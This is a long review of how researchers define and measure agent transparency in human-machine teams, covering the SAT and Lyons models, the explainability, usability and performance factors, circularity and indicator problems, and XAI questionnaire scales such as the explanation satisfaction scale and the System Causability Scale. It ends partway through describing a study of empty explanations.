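# Measuring explainability, usability and performance as transparency factors in human-machine teaming

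## What transparency means when people work with machines

In research on human-machine teams, transparency is how well an interface lets a person understand what a machine is doing, why it is doing it, and what it is likely to do next. The subject belongs mostly to human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Transparency has become more important as machines have moved from carrying out instructions to making their own plans, because people still supervise them and sometimes have to overrule them. It is hard to measure, partly because nobody can observe it directly and partly because researchers disagree on what the word means.

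Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, studied a typical case. Each participant played the commander of several unmanned vehicles of different kinds. Before each mission, participants watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four intelligence messages, only two of which were relevant to the task. A computer program then offered two plans and recommended one. Participants weighed the speed, sensor coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan, then accepted or rejected the recommendation, which was sometimes wrong.

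The program in this case is an agent, which is a machine or program that senses, decides or acts with some independence. The person is the operator, who supervises the agent, directs it or takes advice from it. Together they form a human-machine team, since neither does the whole job alone. The operator works with the agent through an interface, here a screen with a map, some text and a few charts. The operator cannot go and look at the vehicles, so almost all information about the agent's plan has to come through that screen.

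### Seeing through and seeing into

The word "transparent" has two nearly opposite uses in this literature. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". A machine is transparent in the seeing-through sense when its user stops noticing it. Teleoperation, the control of a robot at a distance, is the standard example. With short delays, good feedback and an immersive display, the operator handles remote objects as if no machine were involved. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) describes the same ideal for exoskeletons, robots worn on the body. A perfectly transparent exoskeleton follows the wearer's movements without noticeable resistance.

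In its second, opposite sense, transparency means seeing into the agent. The designer makes the agent conspicuous so that the operator can tell what it is doing and why. An operator choosing between Plan A and Plan B gains nothing from a planner that goes unnoticed, because the operator has to assess the planner's judgement. From here on, this report uses "transparency" only in this second sense.

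### Situation awareness and Chen's model

The most widely used model of seeing-into transparency builds on situation awareness, which is what a person knows about a changing environment. In a 1995 theory, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is anticipating what they will do next. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, illustrates the levels with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft flying close together in a certain area (perception), works out what that formation implies about their objective (comprehension), and judges how likely they are to attack (projection). Each level depends on the one before it, so a pilot who has missed one of the aircraft will probably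 misread the formation as well.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used Endsley's levels to set out what an interface should show about an agent, in what they called the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those projections. The model also draws on earlier work on trust by John Lee, who had proposed that operators should be able to see an automated system's purpose, process and performance in a simplified form that does not overwhelm them.

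Chen and colleagues applied the levels to IMPACT, a US Defense Department project on an interface for one operator supervising many vehicles. Mercado's experiment came out of the same project, so the case above can show what each level adds to the screen.

With level 1 alone, the operator sees the mission's goal, the part each vehicle would play, the proposed routes on a map, and basic readings such as fuel, speed and altitude. The agent's advice is only an instruction, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat", an example Bhaskara gives from Mercado's display. The operator can check that the boat exists and has fuel, but cannot tell why the agent preferred it.

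Level 2 shows the agent's reasons. If the agent passes over the vehicle nearest to the target, the choice looks like a mistake on a level 1 display. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which larger icons stand for vehicles that would arrive sooner, and the opacity of an icon shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. The operator can then see at a glance that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment. Another design shows fuel as a stack of blocks with a red line at the refuelling limit. If a plan would run a vehicle too low, blocks appear beneath the line. Mercado and colleagues used a text box listing the factors behind the recommendation and a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges changed size and colour with each factor.

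Level 3 covers what would happen if the operator accepted the plan. For IMPACT, this meant the time needed to complete the objectives, the probability of success and the limits of the agent's knowledge. Wide margins around a projected path can show uncertainty about how the vehicle will follow it. A colour code can show how far the operator should rely on each input, which matters when, say, the plan depends on a weather report several hours old. In Mercado's version, some wedges and vehicle icons became partly see-through, and a line of text gave the source of the uncertainty, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

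Each SAT level is a kind of information on a display, meant to support the level with the same number in Endsley's model, which is a state of the operator's knowledge. A display can show an accurate level 3 projection even when the operator is busy with an incoming message and has made no projection.

The SAT levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3), without the reasoning (level 2). Most experiments have nonetheless added the levels cumulatively, comparing level 1 with levels 1 and 2, and then with all three. This is a sensible way to test whether fuller displays help, but each step changes both the amount and the kind of information, so a good result for the full display cannot show whether projections alone would have done as well.

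### Lyons's model and information about the human

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), published a year before the SAT model appeared, defined transparency more broadly than the model did. Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, thought earlier work had tied transparency too closely to explanations of a robot's behaviour. He distinguished robot-to-human transparency, which covers what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings, from robot-of-human transparency, which covers what it should convey about its human partner.

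Robot-to-human transparency has four parts. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the general principles that guide how it treats people, including whether it might ever override an instruction. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. Lyons's example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who believes it is returning to base will suspect a fault, but one who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone. The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions. If the operator knows that it combines satellite images with ground sensor readings, and learns that someone has tampered with the sensors, they know to take over more of the navigation. The environment model covers terrain, weather, hostility and time limits, and how these affect what the robot can do.

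Robot-of-human transparency has two parts. The teamwork model covers which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the human, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. A robot that detects overload might recommend taking on more of the work itself, and the operator should be able to see that the robot has judged them to be overloaded.

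The original SAT model has no equivalent of this half of Lyons's account, robot-of-human transparency. The human-robot teams he had in mind need it more as the agent takes on work the operator might otherwise do. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model in that direction by adding information about roles and two-way communication. Experiments have mostly studied the agent's side. Alonso and de la Puente note that few other researchers use the term "robot-of-human transparency", although several have built systems that would qualify.

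Lyons also differs from Chen and colleagues on how transparency comes about. He says it can come from the interface or from training. An operator who learned in a classroom how the robot combines its sensor data has some of the understanding the analytical model calls for, even if the screen never shows how the data are combined. If that understanding counts as transparency, inspecting the screen will miss part of the transparency.

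### Where transparency lies

Behind these differences is a question that the literature has not settled, namely what transparency is a property of.

Definitions of transparency differ in whether they focus on the system, the interface or the operator. *Why is my robot behaving like that* defines it as a mechanism that exposes the robot's decision making. Chen and colleagues define it as a "descriptive quality" of the interface that allows the operator to comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues treat it as a principle of interface design. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of the agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intention. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes transparency in terms of the system's understandability and predictability, and divides it into a display component that works in real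 time and an explanatory component that mostly covers what the system has already done.

Writers can easily switch between these definitions without noticing. Bhaskara cites Chen and colleagues in support of the awareness definition, though Chen and colleagues had defined transparency as a quality of the interface. A 2006 study by Kim and Hinds has also been cited for different definitions. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, quote it as defining transparency as the robot offering explanations, while Lyons says it treats transparency as the user's understanding of why the robot did something unexpected. A robot can offer an explanation that the user doesn't understand, so researchers have to choose which of the two they are measuring.

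If transparency lies in the information disclosed, a researcher can measure it by listing what the display shows about the agent and sorting the items by type, without needing an operator present. Most experiments set their disclosure levels this way. However, a screen that shows every item would get the highest score even if none of them were legible. "High transparency" also refers to different treatments in different experiments. In the convoy-routing experiments by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, the highest level added the age of a report to the agent's stated reason. Mercado's highest level added uncertainty about the recommendation, and a later study by Stowers and colleagues split projections and uncertainty into separate steps.

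If transparency is the interface's capacity to support comprehension, the inventory is only a start. The researcher also has to test the interface with suitable operators doing realistic work, and compare the results with those from another interface while keeping the agent and the task the same. The test should show what the design enables its intended users to understand. If twenty rested participants misread the fuel blocks, that would be fairly strong evidence that the display is opaque, but a single exhausted participant's mistake would not be enough to show this.

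If transparency is the operator's awareness, it has to be measured by testing the operator, for instance by pausing a simulation and asking what the agent will do next. Scores will then rise with training and fall with distraction even when the display stays the same. Two operators with identical screens can therefore have different amounts of transparency, which sounds odd to a designer.

Researchers can also measure transparency with questionnaires. Angelopoulos and colleagues built a scale for *perceived* transparency, which measures how understandable and predictable a robot seems to the person answering. This is useful, but an operator may find the agent's reasons clear and still misunderstand them.

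The definition at the head of this section follows Chen and colleagues in treating transparency as a quality of the interface, and ties that quality to what an operator can comprehend. This seems the most useful choice because it separates what the screen shows, what an operator could understand from it, and what a given operator did understand. The drawback is that researchers cannot observe transparency directly under this definition and have to infer it, chiefly from explainability, usability and task performance.

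### Four terms of measurement

In this kind of inference, a *concept* is the abstract quality the researcher wants to know about, such as the operator's comprehension of why the agent chose Plan A. An *indicator* is something observable that stands in for the concept, such as the share of questions about the agent's reasons that the operator answers correctly. To *operationalise* a concept is to specify the procedure that produces the indicator, which in this example means deciding which questions to ask, when to ask them and how to score the answers.

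*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement. A comprehension test is reliable if an operator whose understanding has not changed scores about the same on two equivalent sets of questions. (The same literature also uses "reliability" to mean how often an agent is right.) *Validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures the intended concept. If operators can pass a test by copying the name of the recommended plan off the screen, it is not a valid test of whether they understood the reasons for the plan, even if its scores are consistent.

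Angelopoulos and colleagues give the question "Is the robot transparent?" as an example of a measurement that can fail. One respondent may take it to be about explanations and another about whether the robot's next move is easy to guess, and a single answer cannot cover both. To address this, the researchers ask many narrower questions and check statistically which of them belong together.

Validity also depends on how the researcher defines transparency. Two careful assistants counting the items on Mercado's display would probably arrive at the same number every time. That number is close to a direct measurement if transparency means the information disclosed, but if it means the operator's awareness, even a careful count describes only the conditions under which awareness might arise.

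## Why explainability, usability and performance are used as factors

The choice of these three factors goes back to research on robot swarms, large groups of simple robots whose overall behaviour emerges from many small interactions. An operator cannot follow hundreds of robots individually, and a real communication link may not carry enough data to show where they all are. Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), in *Transparency*, pointed out that earlier work on swarm transparency had assumed perfect communication. To help designers decide what to include in a swarm interface, they collected the factors that researchers had linked to transparency in the wider literature on human-machine systems and examined how those factors related to one another.

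Later papers present the result as a concept map, a diagram of factors with links between those that influence one another. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) used part of the map to choose measurements for an experiment on displays for supervising robot collectives (swarms and similar groups). In its version of the map, the five factors that directly affect transparency are explainability, usability, performance, information and understanding. Explainability is how well a system conveys reasons and information that operators can understand and use to justify an action. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and pleasantly operators can work with the interface. Performance is how accurately and quickly the team completes its task.

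Indirect factors affect transparency through the direct ones. For example, if a display shows more information than an operator can take in, its explanations fail and it becomes less transparent. Timing, workload, satisfaction, operator capability and situation awareness are also indirect factors. Classifying situation awareness as indirect is odd, because Chen and colleagues built their model of transparency around it.

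To rank the direct factors, Roundtree and colleagues used total degree, a count from graph theory:

total degree = links into the factor + links out of the factor

Explainability, usability and performance had the highest total degrees. A factor's total degree is the number of factors that influence it plus the number it influences. In *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024) cite Roundtree's 2020 dissertation to report that usability interacts with fifteen transparency factors, and they infer from this that usability is useful for assessing transparency.

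Roundtree and colleagues dropped information and understanding from the top group because they reasoned that explainability already covers both, since a system explains itself by using information to promote understanding. A few months later, in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) added two more direct factors, observability (whether the operator can perceive something) and directability (whether the operator can guide the problem solving), but left them out of the top group because they had few links. They also added memorability as an indirect factor to assess one of their measurements. Changing the map to suit each study is reasonable for a working tool, but it makes the ranking less fixed than it may look.

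Including understanding in explainability has a drawback, because operators can also gain understanding from training, as Lyons noted, or from watching the robots move. If understanding appears only as part of explainability, a good comprehension score will count in favour of the explanations whether or not they contributed to it.

Trust is also a direct factor, although it is missing from both 2020 lists. Roundtree and colleagues say their research questions cover the direct factors "exclusive of trust", and Bhagat Smith and colleagues name trust alongside explainability, usability and performance. An interface could therefore do well on all three usual factors while its operators trust the agent far too much.

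### From the map to a measurement

Roundtree and colleagues do not set out the step from the map to the measurements as a formal argument, but their reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Transparency serves the operator's comprehension of the agent.
2. Designers put transparency into an interface through explainability and usability.
3. The team's performance shows the effect of transparency.
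4. So measuring explainability, usability and performance assesses the interface's transparency.

As Chen and colleagues use the term, transparency serves comprehension almost by definition. Roundtree and colleagues start from a similar meaning, defining transparency as the principle of providing easily used information to promote comprehension, but then warn that too much transparency can overload an operator. This warning makes sense only if transparency means the amount of information on the screen, because a display that overloads people does not help them comprehend it.

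The claim about explainability and usability is good advice for designers, since people learn little from a chart they cannot read. But much of usability has nothing to do with the agent. Enlarging the button that accepts a plan, or adding a way to undo a mistaken click, would probably make Mercado's display more usable, but the operator would know no more about why the agent preferred Plan A.

Performance depends on the quality of the agent, the skill of the operator and the difficulty of the task, as well as on the display. A controlled experiment can largely isolate the effect of the display. If the agent and the task stay the same, and the researcher assigns similar operators to each display, a reliable difference in performance must come from the display. However, that difference need not come from better comprehension, since operators might just find the right icon faster.

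The conclusion also does not follow directly from the map. A high total degree shows that researchers have connected one idea with many others, but not that measuring it tells you about any of them. Diet would have many links in a diagram of everything that affects human health, but a doctor would not estimate a patient's blood pressure from what they eat. The number of links also depends on how finely the map divides ideas. If usability is split into ease of learning, speed and satisfaction, its links are spread over three nodes and each one ranks lower.

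Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams collected the factors to help designers achieve transparency. The number of links a factor has is some guide for designers, because changing a well-connected factor is likely to affect many other things. Using a factor to measure transparency instead requires evidence that its scores rise and fall with transparency.

### The circularity objection

Alonso and de la Puente write that transparency improves a system's performance and helps reduce human error. This is a claim about how people work with machines, and it could turn out to be false. Studies cannot test it, however, if they infer transparency from performance. If a researcher concludes that one display is more transparent than another because teams do better with it, the more transparent display will always have the better performance by definition.

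Roundtree and colleagues concluded that an abstract display of robot collectives was more transparent than one showing every robot, because operators of differing abilities performed similarly with it and the teams performed better. Operators using the abstract display also answered more questions correctly about the situation during the task, so performance was not the only evidence.

The objection applies more strongly to Bhagat Smith and colleagues, who compared two redesigned displays with the earlier abstract display. Correct answers to the situation questions fell from about 90% to about 64%. The share of decisions in which the team picked the best site barely changed, from 88.4% to 89.7% with one redesign and 89.0% with the other, although the chosen sites were somewhat better on average. Bhagat Smith and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the redesigned displays were more transparent,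 because the teams performed better with high understandability and usability. They attributed the fall in correct answers to harder questions and harder decisions. That may well be right, but a change in task difficulty also makes performance harder to compare.

Unfavourable results raise the same problem. A review published by DST Group, the Australian defence science agency, covered five experiments that varied how much an agent disclosed. Information about the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some of the experiments additional information made it worse. The extra information may have confused people, or they may have understood the agent better and still done worse, perhaps because reading took up their time. If performance is the measure of transparency, the fuller display counts as less transparent in either case, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished.

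Researchers could use performance as fair evidence of transparency on a given kind of task, without circular reasoning, once they had shown with separate comprehension tests that people perform better with the displays they understand better. Similarly, doctors can treat fever as a sign of infection because laboratory tests identify infections without relying on the patient's temperature.

### Causes and effects as indicators

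Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams describe their factors as ones that "affect transparency or are influenced by transparency", so the collection contains both causes and effects. Total degree does not distinguish between them, because a factor that influences nine others gets the same score as one influenced by nine others.

Roundtree and colleagues list performance among the factors that affect transparency directly, but then measure it as a result of transparency. This may be partly because the word has two uses in this literature. In John Lee's list of what operators should see, performance means the automated system's record of doing its job well or badly, and it makes sense to say that showing this record contributes to transparency. Experimenters measure the success of the whole team, which comes afterwards.

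The distinction matters because causes and effects behave differently as indicators. Measurement specialists call an indicator *reflective* if it results from the quality being measured, and *formative* if it helps make up that quality. Thermometers in a room are reflective indicators of its temperature, so their readings should rise and fall together, and one that differs from the others is probably broken. Income and education are formative indicators of socioeconomic status. Some professors are poor and some rich people left school at sixteen, but this does not mean that income or education was measured badly.

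In symbols, let T be transparency. A reflective indicator x has the form

x = cT + error

where c is how strongly the indicator responds to T. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two such indicators is the product of their two values of c and the variance of T. It is positive whenever both respond to transparency in the same direction, so the indicators should correlate. With formative indicators the equation runs the other way:

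T = ax + by + remainder

Here, x and y do not need to correlate. Dropping one of several reflective indicators makes the measurement somewhat less precise, but dropping a formative indicator changes what the researcher is measuring.

If designers create transparency through explainability and usability, these two factors are formative indicators. An interface can be easy to use but explain very little, so a low correlation between the two scores is no reason to doubt either. Performance and comprehension scores are supposed to be results of transparency, so they should correlate if transparency drives both. Averaging explainability, usability and performance mixes the two kinds of indicator, which makes the average hard to interpret.

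The three factors also turn out to be too few to reveal transparency as something separate. Write E for explainability, U for usability and P for performance, and suppose that T = aE + bU + remainder and P = cT + error. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

P = caE + cbU + combined error

The equation no longer includes transparency. It predicts performance from explainability and usability, and it would fit the data equally well if transparency did not exist.

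Adding a separate comprehension score, K = dT + error, would let researchers test the model. The same substitution gives K = daE + dbU + combined error, so the effects of explainability and usability should have the same ratio, a to b, in the equations for comprehension and performance. There is good reason to expect the ratios to differ in many cases, because better controls can speed up a team without teaching the operator anything about the agent. A difference would show that usability affects performance other than through transparency.

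Such a check is harder to run when the same number is used to measure several factors. In their second 2020 paper, Roundtree and colleagues include the share of situation questions that operators answered correctly in their measures of explainability, observability, performance and understanding. Any apparent agreement among these four factors is therefore partly due to the shared number.

### Three hard cases

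When an agent plans drone searches from a weather report several hours old, its display can be transparent and the search can still fail. The display may show the age of the report and how far off the plan could be, so that operators understand at once that the plan is poor, but they may have no other planner and no time to draw up a route by hand. If they could easily change the route, the same understanding would lead to a better result, so the performance score depends on what operators are able to do as well as on what they know.

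If an agent is right 98 times in 100 and shows only its recommendations, operators who accept everything score 98%. They may well call the interface easy to use, since there is hardly anything to read. If a second display adds the agent's reasons, operators might use them to catch one of the two errors but wrongly overrule three good recommendations, which lowers their score to 96%. Measuring performance alone would then rank the first display higher, even though it tells operators nothing about the agent's reasons.

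The last case is a ship's autopilot that loses its satellite signal and starts to estimate its position from speed and heading. The screen still shows a smooth track, with no sign of the change. In an hour's trial the estimate drifts only slightly, so the ship stays close to its course. The crew like the interface and find its explanations clear, even though they are based on the wrong position, so explainability, usability and performance all score high. To find the problem, a researcher would have to introduce the fault on purpose and ask the crew where the position on the screen was coming from.

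Defenders of the three factors can reply that several imperfect indicators can still guide design. This argument holds for the drones and the 98% agent, provided the researcher reports the scores separately. Clear explanations with poor performance suggest a problem with the agent or the controls, while good performance with poor explanations suggests that people are following advice they cannot assess. The argument fails for the autopilot, where none of the indicators reveals the fault.

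The reply has some practical support. Operators in the first experiment on the abstract display relied heavily on pop-up windows, and some repeated commands to abandon sites they had already abandoned. Bhagat Smith and colleagues responded by putting a large red cross over abandoned sites and showing each collective's progress towards a decision on its icon. Surplus abandon commands fell from 2.7% to 0.1% or less. The best available site's share of abandoned sites fell from 43.6% to 13.2% with one redesign and 6.9% with the other. The earlier results came from a different group of people working on somewhat different problems, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the designers could use the measurements to identify specific faults and fix them without an overall transparency score.

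### Other ways to divide up transparency

Other researchers have divided transparency into parts that do not include performance. *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture* (Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, 2021) places interpretability, explainability and predictability under transparency. Interpretability usually means how well a person can understand how a system works. Hepworth and colleagues treat transparency as contributing to situation awareness, which in turn contributes to effective teams. Because task performance is not one of the parts, researchers who use this scheme can test whether transparency improves performance without assuming the answer.

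The scheme also gives more weight to predictability, which Roundtree and colleagues treat as only an indirect factor. This seems right, since transparency is partly about what the agent will do next. Predictability is also fairly easy to test by asking operators what the swarm will do next and comparing their answers with what it does.

Adams, who worked on the 2019 collection of factors, gave a similar description in the abstract of a 2021 talk at Oregon State University. She called transparency the overall concept for a broad set of characteristics that people need in order to understand a system's intent, plans and reasoning. On that view, the characteristics make up transparency, and there is no reason to expect them all to correlate.

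Research that treats people and robots as interdependent teammates uses observability, predictability and directability. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) bases its transparency goal on the first two. It adapts a standard control loop, in which a system monitors its surroundings, analyses them, plans and acts, to a project with emergency-response drones. One of the models that the software maintains while running tracks each drone's current task so that the interface can show it to the operator. Predictability includes how the machine's reliability changes over time and under what circumstances, information that would have helped the crew of the imaginary ship.

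Directability is different because an operator can understand an agent completely and still be unable to steer it. It fits better as a condition for turning understanding into results. The drone operators with the old weather report had observability but not directability, and a researcher who measured both would know why their search failed.

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) distinguishes transparency from explainability, and interpretability from understandability. When explainability and understandability are separate terms, a researcher is less tempted to attribute everything the operator understands to the explanations.

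*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with human-swarm teams in emergencies, separates transparency, traceability and explainability. Transparency means that people can understand the system's operations. Traceability means that they can reconstruct and audit a decision afterwards from tamper-proof records. Explainability means giving people reasons suited to their role when they need them, so that they can anticipate what the swarm will do and intervene. Unfiltered information could overwhelm them. The National Academies use "explainability" for information about what a system has already done, so two studies that both report it may have measured different things.

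Traceability is a useful addition because investigators can test it without looking at task performance, by trying to reconstruct a decision from the records. A swarm could pass that test and still confuse its operator during the mission. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also places some of the responsibility for explainability in the software that combines the sensor data, well before the interface. If that software discards the source of each reading, no later change to the display can show the operator which sensor led to a recommendation.

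## Measuring explainability

An explainability score can measure at least four things: how much the system disclosed, how good its explanations looked to an expert, how satisfied recipients were with them, or how faithfully they reflected what caused the agent's action. Suppose the planner in Mercado's experiment recommends Plan A and displays as a reason that Plan A's vehicles have better sensors. A researcher could record that the screen gave a reason, ask a specialist whether the reason is clear, ask the operator whether it was satisfying, or test whether the sensors influenced the recommendation.

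| Quality | Where the score comes from | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An inventory of what the display shows | The operator had the chance to see the information |
| Goodness | A specialist who reads the explanation without doing the task | The explanation has no obvious defects |
| Satisfaction | The operator, after using the system | The operator feels that they understand the system |
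| Faithfulness | Tests on the agent, such as changing its inputs | The stated reason did influence the action |

Roundtree and colleagues' definition of explainability does not require the reasons to be true. An operator could justify accepting Plan A by pointing to the sensors even if the planner had ignored them. Disclosure may not count toward explainability either. Verhagen uses "transparency" for disclosing information and "explainability" for clarifying it, so on his usage, listing what the screen shows cannot measure explainability.

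### The goodness checklist and the satisfaction scale

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) often use two questionnaires from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a journal version of that paper, revised them slightly.

The goodness checklist has seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation has enough detail and whether it shows how reliable the tool is. Researchers who did not build the system should answer them. Because they judge the explanation apart from the task, their approval is weak evidence that it would help an operator during a mission. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, also object that yes-or-no answers cannot capture differences of degree. Still, *Position* (2020) argues that while satisfaction ratings work for one explanation or a few,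 evaluating large numbers of explanations will require better methods of the goodness type.

Users answer much the same questions on the satisfaction scale after they have worked with the system. They rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that, for example, they know how the tool works, the explanation seems complete, and it is useful for their goals. The 2018 version has eight items, and the 2023 version omits the one about knowing when to trust the tool, leaving seven. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and they warn in the journal version that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

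The usual evidence of reliability for such scales is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different items:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Alpha approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Hoffman and colleagues report 0.86, but the only respondents they have described by that point are 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers, who judged whether each item was essential for measuring satisfaction. The figure may therefore show the consistency of those judgements rather than that of users' ratings. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an adequate alpha of 0.746 from participants who used the scale to rate explanations of a machine-learning system.

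The evidence of validity is weaker. The 35 judges mostly thought the items relevant, but Hoffman and colleagues counted a judge as supporting an item even if the judge called it "useful" rather than "essential". Even with this lenient rule, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the lowest average was below the minimum of 0.50 that the paper cites.

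Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers from the researchers' own institute rated the explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.08). The average of 42.75 is above the maximum of 40 for eight items, so either it is a misprint or the volunteers used a longer version. A larger problem is that the bad explanations had several flaws at once. The volunteers may have marked them down for being sparse, so the test cannot show whether they would have noticed an error in a detailed, well-written explanation.

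Other researchers sometimes use the same items under a different name. The "Explainability Scale" in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) consists of the items in Hoffman's satisfaction scale. Its score describes how users felt, but a reader who sees only the label would reasonably assume that it describes the system.

Asking about understanding separately from satisfaction may not help. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) collected 996 ratings from 166 people on six qualities of explanations from a tool that identifies fake reviews, including satisfaction, understandability and trust. The items for each quality were internally consistent, but satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so the two scores were in effect one measurement.

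### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, took a different model, the ten-item System Usability Scale that designers have used since the 1980s. Their System Causability Scale measures how far an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding, and how effectively, efficiently and agreeably it does so. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5. Some are about content, for instance that the explanations helped them understand cause and effect or did not contradict one another. Others are about the interface, such as being able to change the level of detail. The score is simple:

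score = sum of the ten ratings / 50

Holzinger and colleagues illustrate it with one physician's ratings of a standard tool for estimating the ten-year risk of coronary artery disease. The ratings added up to 43, which gives a score of 0.86. The researchers report no other data and say that an evaluation study was under way.

The lowest possible score on the causability scale is 0.2, not 0, because the lowest rating is 1. Someone who is neutral about everything scores 0.6. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes the score as running from 0 to 1, with 0.68 as average, and cites Holzinger and colleagues for this. But Holzinger and colleagues give an average of 68 for the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100. The equivalent position on the causability scale would be 0.2 + 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.744, and there is no evidence that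 this is average either.

All ten statements are also favourable, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will give a high score. The usability scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, which makes this tendency easier to spot.

Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated the scale into Italian in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* and asked 15 experts which statements were necessary. Only about half chose the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, so the Italian version leaves it out. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, an evaluation of a web tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer, used that statement and only one other to report the tool's "explainability". Attanasio and Mortezapour did not test whether scores on the Italian version stay stable over time.

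The scale may not transfer well to human-machine teams. Its first statement, for example, is that the data included all the relevant known causal factors. A physician knows the main risk factors for heart disease and can check whether a tool uses them, but a drone operator can often only guess at what a planner should have considered.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* used the scale more modestly, to guide interviews. Domain experts filled in an adapted version after each round of working with an agent, and the researchers used their answers to choose follow-up questions. This seems a good way to use a scale with so little validation, because if an expert reports inconsistent explanations, the interviewer can ask which ones.

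### Newer scales

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, tested their scale much more thoroughly. Its 18 items cover a person's whole exchange with a system, including follow-up questions. With 238 participants, alpha was 0.956. Thirty-five of them answered again four weeks later, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. Participants who saw a well-designed exchange rated it 71 out of 90 on average, compared with 58 for a deliberately worse version.

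The groups differed clearly, but individual ratings overlapped a good deal. A classifier trained on the ratings correctly identified which version a person had seen only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations in the worse versions were less varied and poorly suited to the user's questions and knowledge. Wijekoon and colleagues did not list false explanations among the defects, so their test shows that the scale detects poor communication.

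The scale closest to human-machine teaming comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compared explanation methods in an experiment on people working with agents. Its survey items fell into three groups, interpreted as transparency, usability and simulatability (roughly, whether a person can work out what the agent would do). The groups' alphas were between 0.81 and 0.83. Because the combined score includes usability, researchers cannot use it to test whether more usable interfaces give better explanations.

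*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) measures whether people understand the inputs that an explanation mentions. The others rely on this understanding without measuring it. If the screen gives "loiter time" as the reason for choosing Plan A, an operator who does not know the term cannot understand the reason.

Most XAI researchers do not test explainability with people, so they never choose a scale for measuring it. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a technique, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study. A keyword search will miss studies that use other wording, and some of these papers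 may make no claim about human users. Even if the search missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be about 7%.

### Satisfaction with empty and false explanations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 people to decide when hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. During practice, a third of the participants saw the right answers with no explanation. Another third saw the answers with empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest saw the answers with useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments.

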